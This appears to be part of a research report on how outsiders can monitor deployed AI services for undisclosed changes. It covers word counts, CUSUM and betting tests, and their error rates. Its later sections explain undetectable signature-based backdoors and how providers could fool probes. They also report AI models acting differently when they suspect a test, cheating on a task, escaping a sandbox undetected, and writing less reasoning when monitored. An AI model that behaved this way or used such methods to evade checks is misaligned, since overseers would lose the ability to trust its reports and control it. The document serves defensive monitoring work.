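Excess vocabulary can serve as an alarm without access to any model, and it covers everyone who publishes in a field, including people who would never admit to using AI. Its main weakness is delay. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) first reported their results in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, 19 months after ChatGPT's release. With data up to June 2024, they estimated that at least 10% of that year's abstracts had been written with AI help. With data for the whole year, the minimum rose to 13.5%, partly because papers take months to appear and perhaps also because more people were using AI.

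Published text also mixes the output of many models, which dilutes a fault in any one of them. If a model helps write a share $w$ of all texts, and a fault raises the share of those texts containing some word by $d$, the overall share rises by only $wd$. For a model that helps with 5% of abstracts, the word would have to appear in an extra 20% of its texts to raise the total by one percentage point, the level at which Kobak and colleagues count a common word as excess. A smaller rise would be enough for a very rare word to stand out. The fault would also have to last long enough to affect many texts, and its traces would have to survive editing. GPT-4o's flattering update was live for about five days, and authors would have deleted the Thai characters that Claude inserted into English text in 2025.

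Even a clear excess of certain words rarely identifies a model, and it indicates the model's generation better than its company. *Beyond Via* (2026) compares how often eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic use particular words when they rewrite the same texts. Such differences are useful in an experiment, but a reader of a published paper has neither the prompt nor the original draft. Models from different companies can also share habits. In Lee's tests, EXAONE, a Korean model from late 2024, used that year's typical words in 95% of its abstracts, about as often as GPT-4o mini.

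These studies have revealed how widely people use AI, often without disclosing it, but none has exposed a manipulated or faulty deployment.

### OpenAI's goblins and faster sources

Word counts have come closest to exposing a fault in a single system in OpenAI's own investigation of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025 that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. A later analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. While training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to other responses.

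The overuse of "delve" may have a similar origin. *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* gives training on human preferences as the most likely cause.

OpenAI could trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins because it counted words in its own traffic and knew which model and personality had produced each response. Outsiders noticed the habit in their own conversations, and PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes a user who reported it on X. Outsiders also found OpenAI's attempt to suppress the habit, a line about goblins in the system prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces Ethan Mollick's post about that line, dated April 28, 2026. OpenAI published its explanation a day later.

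Social posts are a much faster source than papers and usually name the product, though publicity can inflate their number. Code repositories may be better for counting because they record the time of every change, and some coding agents add their names to their work. An observer could track an agent's wording day by day and run the same comparison on earlier weeks as a placebo test, but would have to allow for changes in the projects people give it.

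Word frequencies can also be tracked in peer reviews. Researchers first noticed some of the marker words, including "commendable" and "meticulous", in reviews for AI conferences. Reviewers for a conference all write within the same few weeks, so a change is easier to date than in journal articles, but many conferences release the reviews only months later. Daily probes avoid this delay and also test a known model, whereas reviews, like papers, seldom show which model the writer used.

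## Combining signals into a monitor with known error rates

A small group can afford to probe dozens of systems every day. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost, because a monitor that tests continually will keep raising them by chance. The group therefore has to work out how many false alarms to expect and check that figure against its own results.

### False alarms in 1.66 million tests

The logprob field study by Chauvin and colleagues covered 189 endpoints. Testing that many endpoints hourly would require about 1.66 million tests a year (189 × 24 × 365). With a 1% false alarm rate, about 16,600 of those tests would indicate a change when nothing had changed.

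Real changes are much rarer. The study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which comes to about 163 a year for 189 endpoints. With $M$ as the number of real changes, $d$ as the share that the monitor detects, $N$ as the number of tests and $\alpha$ as the false alarm rate,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{dM}{dM+\alpha N}$$

Suppose the monitor misses nothing ($d = 1$) and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise 163 real alarms and 1,656 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. For nine in ten to be real, it would have to be about one in 92,000.

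This calculation assumes that all the suspected changes were real, that each set off a single alarm, and that every endpoint had the same false alarm rate. In practice, a few unstable endpoints may cause most of the false alarms.

The expected number of false alarms doesn't depend on whether the tests are independent, but the timing of those alarms does. Each test in the study covered 48 hourly samples, so two tests an hour apart shared 47 of them. One unusual sample could therefore cause a long run of false alarms. If each run contained ten, the 1,656 false alarms would form 166 episodes, and about half of all episodes would be real changes.

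The study used a threshold of 12 standard deviations, although 3.1 would give a false alarm rate of 0.1% if the results were normally distributed. The higher threshold seems reasonable because the researchers had no record of real changes with which to tune it, and some endpoints were very noisy. They also calculated each standard deviation from the latest 100 test results, which overlap so much that they contain only 147 samples. After a few calm days, an endpoint could therefore look far steadier than it was.

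Without the assumption of a normal distribution, even 12 standard deviations guarantee little. For any distribution with a known average and standard deviation, the probability of a value at least $c$ standard deviations above the average is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

For $c=12$ that is 0.7%, which would allow up to 11,400 false alarms a year. The study reported 37 changes in roughly 375,000 endpoint-hours, which gives a tighter limit. Even if all 37 were false, there was about one false report per 10,000 tests.

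### CUSUM

A strict threshold for each test misses small, lasting changes. Chauvin and colleagues mention an alternative, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The chart adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence.

To look for a fall in a score $x_t$ with a normal average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the observer first calculates how far each reading is below average, $z_t=(\mu-x_t)/\sigma$. The running sum starts at $C_0=0$ and follows the rule

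$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The observer raises an alarm when the cumulative sum $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum can't fall below zero, so a good month doesn't hide a later decline. The observer usually sets $k$ to half the shift they want to detect.

MarginLab's daily coding test can serve as an example. A model that passes 58% of 50 tasks averages 29 passes a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. In this invented run, $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 5, and the model gets worse after day 3:

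| Day | Tasks passed | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 31 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 27 | 0.57 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 23 | 1.71 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 26 | 0.86 | 3.21 |
| 9 | 24 | 1.43 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.14 | 4.79 |
| 11 | 26 | 0.86 | 5.14 |

The alarm comes on day 11. No single day would have set off MarginLab's daily alarm, which requires 22 passes or fewer. The sum last stood at zero on day 3, which suggests the decline began around then and helps narrow a changelog search.

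If the readings are independent and normally distributed, and $k$ is 0.5, a standard approximation gives the average number of readings before a false alarm:

$$2\left(e^{\,h+1.166}-h-2.166\right)$$

For $h=5$, the time between false alarms is about 940 readings, or two and a half years of daily tests. Detecting a real shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 readings. Raising $h$ to 10 doubles that delay to 20 readings but increases the time between false alarms to about 141,000 readings. With hourly readings from 189 endpoints, there would be roughly 12 false alarms a year, compared with 1,656 in the earlier example. Each reading has to come from fresh samples, since overlapping windows would make the readings dependent on each other.

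A CUSUM chart also depends heavily on its baseline. If the baseline were 58% but the model's true pass rate had always been 56%, every day would add a little to the sum, and a false alarm would come about every 110 days instead of every 940. A week of testing at 50 tasks a day can easily produce a two-point error in the baseline. The chart can also be too slow to detect short faults. Claude Code's harness fault in January 2026 lasted two or three days, so it would have had to be severe to set off the alarm in time.

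### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary p-value is meant for a single test. If an observer recalculates it ten times as the sample grows, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the probability of a false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with more recalculations. CUSUM doesn't solve this, because an unchanged system will eventually set it off.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a test whose total false alarm probability stays below a chosen limit even if the observer checks after every answer. It works like a series of bets with imaginary money:

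1. The observer starts with $1 and sends the same prompt to a baseline version of the model and to the current one.
2. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The baseline's score is $b_t$ and the current model's is $b'_t$.
3. A small neural network $\phi$ converts each score to a number between −½ and ½. Its training rewards it for giving higher numbers to the baseline than to the current model, but it trains only on earlier answers, so it has to place its bet before seeing the new ones.
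4. The observer multiplies the money by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

5. The observer raises an alarm if $W_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is $20 for a limit of 5%.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets the observer ignore small changes. With $\varepsilon=0$, any change counts. If the model is the same, both scores then come from the same distribution, the factor averages exactly 1, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. A result called Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee about the whole series:

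$$P(W_t\text{ ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

Suppose each prompt multiplies the money by either 1.2 or 0.8. If nothing has changed, both are equally likely, and the average stays at $1. If a change makes 1.2 come up 60% of the time, the money typically grows by 2% per prompt and reaches $20 after about 150 prompts.

Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open-weight models, and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 version closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in 24 repetitions per model. Twenty-four repetitions are too few to establish a 5% rate by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to trust it.

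They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on tasks that had nothing to do with safety. The most toxic version, trained on a mixture that included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An observer should therefore probe subjects that an update was not meant to affect. But the test needs a reliable way to score answers, and it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

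With a closed model, the observer has to use saved baseline answers and should use each in only one bet. If the observer reuses answers, the network can learn their peculiarities and win money even when the model hasn't changed.

A long period without change can also slow the test. In the example, the money typically shrinks by 2% per prompt when nothing has changed, so after 500 prompts less than a hundredth of a cent would be left. Detecting a change would then take about 650 prompts instead of 150. A network that learns to make smaller bets loses less. The observer can also start a new test each month with a threshold of $240, which keeps the false alarm probability for the whole year below 5%. Detecting a change in the example would then take about 270 prompts.

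CUSUM is better for a low-effort first test, where speed matters and a false alarm creates only a little follow-up work. The betting test is better for a claim the group intends to publish, because a critic can't object that the group kept looking until it found something.

### From a cheap trigger to a human inquiry

A layered monitor runs a one-token test every hour, using logprob tracking where an endpoint returns logprobs and B3IT where it doesn't. After an alarm, the monitor repeats the test with fresh samples. If the repeat also detects a change, the monitor runs refusal and task probes to check whether the change affects anything users would notice.

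Running a second test after each alarm greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the hourly test produces 163 real alarms and 1,656 false ones, and the second test has a false alarm rate of 1% and detects 80% of real changes. About 130 real alarms and 17 false ones will remain, so the share that are real rises from 9% to 89%. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. Repeating a test a minute later on the same overloaded server may reproduce the same mistake.

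The observer can also filter out false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist, as in the four-day rule that Chauvin and colleagues used for B3IT. If a daily check has a 5% false alarm rate and the days are independent, the probability of four false alarms in a row is about six in a million. But this rule would discard any real fault that the provider fixed within three days, so the observer should log short alarms even without investigating them all.

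Refusal and task probes also need to run on their own schedule. A one-token test through the API would have missed both the new biology filter on Claude Fable 5 and the memory bug in Claude Code, so it would not have triggered the later layers.

When an alarm survives the automatic checks, a person can investigate in roughly this order:

1. Check whether the monitor's own software, account or settings have changed.
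2. Compare the result with a control, such as the same model at another provider.
3. Compare the provider's app with its API.
4. Look for an explanation in changelogs, status pages and published system prompts.
5. Search for complaints dated before the alarm became public.
6. Send the provider dated examples and ask what happened.

Before opening a changelog, the investigator should write down the day the change seems to have begun. A busy provider announces something most weeks, so it's easy to find an update that roughly fits.

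### Records, secret probes and controls

Observers should store every raw answer, not just its score. Researchers often find mistakes in their grading later, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4's code formatting, and can correct them only if they still have the answers. Besides the route and the response's extra fields, the record should include the time, the token count, and the product and probe versions. To prove later that nobody has edited the file, observers can publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes.

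A provider that recognises a monitor's questions could keep answering them as before while changing everything else. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility for their own test, whose usual prompt is now public. They add that a provider could also store old logprobs for very short prompts and return those. They think either trick would risk detectable inconsistencies, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

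A monitoring group can make it harder for a provider to treat its probes specially by keeping most of them secret and replacing some every month. New probes should run alongside the old ones for a few weeks so that a change of questions isn't mistaken for a change in the system. A fixed public set is still useful for comparing results over the years. If the secret probes show a lasting change and the public ones don't, the provider may be treating the public ones specially. The group can publish secret probes after retiring them so that others can check its work.

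Providers can also hinder monitoring unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices used in the study, this would raise the yearly cost of taking one logprob sample an hour from 14 cents to about $1.70.

A control separates changes in the system from faults in the monitor. It can be the same model at a second provider, or a local copy of an open-weight model that the group never updates. With $A$ as the result at the monitored endpoint and $B$ as the result at the control, the change to explain is

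$$D=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

If refusals rise from 4% to 10% at the endpoint and from 4% to 9% at the control, only one percentage point of the increase is specific to the endpoint. The other five probably come from the observer's own software or, if the control is another provider, from an update that both received.

### Measuring the monitor's own errors

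A frozen local copy can also help to measure false alarms, because every alarm it sets off is false. If $n$ independent tests on an unchanged system produce no alarms, the false alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A year of daily tests without an alarm therefore shows only that the false alarm rate is below 0.8%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the observer needs about 3,000 tests without an alarm. On a commercial endpoint, the observer can compare ten logprob samples with ten more taken minutes later, when a real change is unlikely. Three thousand such tests would cost about $1 at GPT-4.1's prices. Neither method covers everything that makes commercial endpoints fluctuate, such as slow changes in traffic over a week, so the actual false alarm rate may be higher than measured.

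The group can measure how often the monitor misses changes by planting some. One member secretly redirects a few probes to a neighbouring model, a fine-tuned local copy or a version with a different system prompt, and the others handle the alarms as usual. If the monitor catches 20 out of 20 planted changes, its miss rate for changes of that kind is below 14%, with 95% confidence. The group can also count how many of the changes announced by providers the monitor had already detected, although providers are probably more likely to announce large changes than small ones.

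### The 2026 test of voting questions

These error rates mean little if the monitor tests a different product from the one people use. A large test before the US midterm elections had this problem. Gardner (2026) published the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search results. They used the exact wording of popular Google searches to match what voters want to know.

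In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. 32% of voting questions in Spanish went unanswered, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

NPR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

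How conclusive this reply is depends on the number of web answers. With 50 answers from each interface, about a third of them wrong, chance alone could produce a difference of 18 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 33% to 25%, the researchers would need about 500 answers from each interface, and more if the answers covered only a few questions. They would also have to query both interfaces on the same days, since election information changes.

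Anthropic's objection is plausible because companies add election features to their apps. On October 20, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now had direct access to voting information from Democracy Works. A program that calls an OpenAI model directly may not get this information. ChatGPT's answers could also have improved that week without any change to the model, so a monitor should record new product features as well as model updates.

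Results from a developer interface still matter, because other companies build products on it. In a 2024 test of election questions, Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, and invented a service for it. A Meta spokesperson replied that "Llama 2 is a model for developers", not what the public would use to ask about elections. But the Los Angeles Times article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) pointed out that anyone could use Llama 2 through chatbot sites such as Poe. Evaluators should therefore record the product they tested as well as the model.

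The mix of questions should match real use too. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, but only about 0.01% (roughly one in 50 of the election conversations) asked whom or what to vote for. A test made up mostly of requests for endorsements would therefore reveal little about what Claude's users usually see. Google searches are a reasonable substitute where a provider publishes no such figures, though people may ask a chatbot different things.

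### What a small monitor would cost

The following budget covers 20 endpoints, refusal probes on three models and one coding agent. It uses the published costs of earlier monitors, mostly at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Layer | Schedule | Cost per year | Trouble it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token test | Hourly, 20 endpoints | Up to $44 | New weights, quantization, swapped models, new serving software |
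| Identity audit | Monthly, 20 endpoints | $161 | Resellers that served the wrong model from the start |
| Refusal probes | Weekly, 100 pages with five repeats, three models | $1,375 | Changed filters and content rules |
| Control for refusals | The same pages at a second provider, one model | $458 | Faults in the monitor or at one host |
| Short questions | Daily, 100 algebra questions, 20 endpoints | $277 | A broad loss of accuracy |
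| Coding tasks | Daily, 50 tasks, one subscription | $2,400 | Faults in the harness, lower effort settings |
| Public posts, citations and changelogs | Weekly | Staff time | Altered system prompts, planted web pages, misbehaving agents |

The total is about $4,700 a year, half of it for the coding tasks. Newer models can cost much more. AI Watchman's rounds cost about three to four times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.1, which would raise refusal probes from $458 to between $1,250 and $1,750 per model.

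Staff time will probably cost more than all the probes. Asking 50 voting questions three times each in three apps every week produces 450 answers, which is seven and a half hours of work at a minute per answer. Investigating alarms also takes time, so the group should choose its thresholds based on how many alarms it can handle. With a CUSUM threshold of 10, hourly tests of 20 endpoints would produce about one false alarm a year if the readings behaved as the formula assumes. At the rate in the field study, the same endpoints would have about 17 real changes a year.

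## What outside signals cannot show, and what providers could disclose

A monitoring group can estimate how often it misses a swapped model or an altered system prompt by planting such changes and counting how many it catches. It can't do this for a backdoor in someone else's model, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Other problems can stay hidden if a model behaves differently on inputs that look like a test, or if a provider restricts what outsiders can measure.

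### How many probes miss a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share $q$ of the prompts an observer might send, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Suppose the trigger is an unusual phrase that appears in one prompt in 10,000. A set of 1,000 prompts will miss it 90% of the time, and a set of 10,000 will miss it 37% of the time. The observer needs about 30,000 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing it.

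These prompts all have to be different. Refusal probes that cover 100 pages five times a week produce 26,000 answers a year from each model, but they test only 100 texts and would miss this trigger 99% of the time. The hourly one-token test sends the letter "x" 8,760 times a year, which will never set off the backdoor if "x" isn't the trigger.

An attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token sequences. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains almost 1,000 such sequences, so it has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including any particular one. An observer would need three trillion of these prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, which would cost about $9 billion at $3 per million input tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues used. The observer would also have to recognise the response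 as abnormal, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a program with a subtle security flaw.

### A backdoor that no query can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor and secretly sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits of their application. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect such a backdoor by sending inputs and reading the answers, even if the tester can also query the original model.

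The construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature $s$ for a message $m$. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The attacker builds this check into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. With $h$ as the original model and $\tilde h$ as the backdoored one,

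$$\tilde h(m,s)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature for } m\\ h(m,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs don't carry a valid signature, so the backdoored model gives the same answers on them as the model without the backdoor. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which would mean breaking the signature scheme.

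The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. A test counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. Brute force would eventually work, but it could take far too long to be practical. If one random string in $2^{128}$ were a valid signature, a tester sending a billion probes a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

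The theorem is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and not about chatbots. But a chatbot's provider could get the same effect by running the signature check in the software around the model, without changing the weights.

An attacker who can only plant poisoned training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the model learns that rule only from labelled examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

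This result is little help to outsiders, because the defender needs the model's weights and a supply of known triggers. The backdoor that researchers planted with 250 documents used a simple phrase as its trigger, not cryptography, but an outsider would still have had to guess the phrase.

An outsider with a leaked trigger could send it to the model and show that the backdoor exists. With the signature construction, however, even a large collection of leaked triggers would not help anyone make a new one.

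### Backdoors added after monitoring begins

An observer who can't find a backdoor's trigger may still notice when somebody installs the backdoor, because training a model to respond to a secret phrase may shift its logprobs for "x". Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes their test is meant to detect, but they didn't try it on one. A backdoor would also set off the same alarm as a routine update.

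This approach fails if the backdoor predates the baseline. Poisoned web pages can plant a backdoor during a model's original training, and every version that outsiders have tested would then contain it. With an open-weight model, an observer can compare the endpoint with the published weights, as the rank-based uniformity test does. This might expose a backdoor that the provider added, but not one already in the published weights.

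The approach also fails to detect a signature check that runs alongside the model. The original weights don't change, so the logprobs stay the same for every prompt without a valid signature.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can be enough on its own to trigger some failures. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test.

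The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would suspect a test when asked about voting deadlines.

Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. It counted transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this behaviour made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

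Models may suspect that a probe is a test even when it looks like ordinary use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55% even when the system prompt described real use. Their estimates were about as high or higher with an empty system prompt, which many API probes use. But a model that can make such an estimate may not consider the question during a normal task. This is why Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examine both whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they tend to do so.

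A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The second possibility also matters outside laboratories. Anthropic says that in the four incidents in which Claude got into real companies' systems during security tests, its instructions described a simulation without internet access.

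Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about what happens when a model knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming a purpose for the evaluation had a large effect, and the correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

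By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one sentence cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The sentence said the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the test's purpose. That could reconcile the two results. Peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

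For a monitor that tracks a system over time, a constant bias would matter less than a changing one. Let $a$ be the share of probes that the model recognises as tests, $r_{\text{test}}$ its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises them, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate when it doesn't. The monitor will measure

$$r=a\,r_{\text{test}}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the probes it recognises and 34% of those it doesn't, as in peralice's experiment, and an update raises the share it recognises from 20% to 80%. The measured rate of cheating will fall from about 29% to 12%, but users who give the model real work will see no improvement.

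An observer can check for this problem by giving the model the same task in two forms, one that resembles a benchmark and one copied from real use. Different results suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Matching results are less informative, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests. One-token tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure whether the model's output has changed, not whether it behaves well. However, a provider can still recognise them.

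### Caching and blocked probes

Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider can practically hide a model change by returning stored logprobs only when prompts are very short. If 20 logprobs take up 120 bytes, storing them for each of 100,000 one-token prompts requires 12 megabytes. Covering every two-token prompt would require 1.2 terabytes, and every three-token prompt 120,000 terabytes. A secret prompt of three or four random tokens therefore prevents a provider from preparing all the answers in advance, at practically no extra cost to the observer.

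A provider could still notice that the same odd prompt arrives every hour and save the answer for reuse. Observers can use several accounts, vary the timing and compare the results with those from prompts they have rarely used. No researcher has documented a provider cheating this way. Providers can also openly refuse short probes, which is simpler.

Chauvin and colleagues could tell to the hour when OpenAI's 16-token minimum took effect on OpenRouter, because their requests began to return an error. The minimum did not apply to OpenAI's own API, which is evidence against a deliberate attempt to stop monitoring. A change in how OpenRouter connected to OpenAI could also have introduced the minimum.

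Logprobs are often unavailable from the start. Of 710 reachable OpenRouter endpoints, 164 (23%) returned them. The share may be different outside OpenRouter.

### Hidden reasoning, terms of use and silence

Many providers hide some or all of a model's reasoning, so an outsider may see a wrong answer or an unauthorised action without the text that might explain it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding this text.

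Publishing a model's reasoning would help less than it used to. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra didn't need to write down any steps to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

Another AISI experiment suggests how much a monitor can miss when it sees only actions. Researchers asked Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the least protected sandbox, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught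 nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An outsider usually sees even less than this monitor did, because most of an agent's actions never reach a public website.

Terms of use can rule out technically easy tests. They often forbid automated collection from chat apps or attempts to get around safeguards. A group that obeys them may have to test the API while the public uses the app. Anthropic objected to this mismatch in the test of voting questions.

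An observer who finds a change can ask the provider about it, but Chauvin and colleagues got no explanation from any of the four companies whose responses they describe. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of wrongdoing, since a company may be protecting a supplier's secrets or may not have kept a record that would answer the question.

### Changelogs, fixed versions and system prompts

A complete, dated changelog would probably be the most useful disclosure for outside monitors. It would help researchers explain alarms and let them measure how many changes they miss. If a provider listed 40 changes and a monitor had caught 30, the monitor's detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%.

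Providers have some good reasons not to announce everything immediately. If a provider announces that a filter has just closed a certain loophole, attackers learn what to try at other companies. Hardware details can reveal costs and contracts. A provider could avoid most of these problems by saying immediately that it had changed the weights, filter, system prompt or serving software, and giving the details later.

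A company can disclose a restriction without abandoning its purpose, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using the model to develop frontier models, but that silently changing requests was a serious mistake. Anthropic kept the restriction and made it visible, so users could tell when it applied.

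Fixed versions help researchers repeat experiments and let developers update when they are ready, but old versions take up hardware and may keep old weaknesses. Behaviour can also change under a fixed name if the provider changes the filters or the serving software. Providers could keep each old version running slowly on a little hardware for a year after its replacement, and offer it only for comparison. Outsiders could then also recover a baseline that nobody had recorded.

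Providers can publish system prompts with little effort, and reporters used Grok's published prompt to spot a new instruction a day before Grok gave its worst answers. Keeping prompts secret offers limited protection, since users often extract them anyway. The main weakness of publishing them is that outsiders can't verify that the published prompt is the one in use. They can run it through the API and compare the answers with the app's, but a difference could also come from filters, memory or web search.

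### Logprobs and proofs of identity

Providers have a better argument for withholding logprobs. Earlier research that Chauvin and colleagues cite used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and to work out private details of a model's design. The second attack is possible because a model calculates its scores by multiplying a shorter list of $d$ internal numbers, $x$, by a fixed matrix $W$:

$$z=Wx$$

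A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might have only 8,000 internal numbers. No matter how many lists of scores an attacker collects, at most 8,000 can be independent, and counting the independent ones reveals $d$. With more work, the attacker can also learn much of $W$.

An outside monitor needs far less information than this attack does. A provider could return five logprobs for the first token only, round them to two decimal places, and withhold them from requests that use settings to move chosen tokens up the list. Monitors could still detect large changes, although rounding would hide some of the smallest ones.

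A provider could also prove that an answer came from a particular model. One method, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues note that each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. Another method, TOPLOC, needs less computation and uses a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and neither would show that the model is free of backdoors.

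To rule out a backdoor, outsiders would need proof of how the company trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such a proof, but show that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proof would have to cover those numbers too, and producing it would take considerably more computing than training alone.

### Legal protection for researchers

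Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies may sue to discourage outside research, as some social media companies have done. In 2023, for example, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later counted Grok's sexualised images, over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but a small group may be unable to afford even a successful defence.

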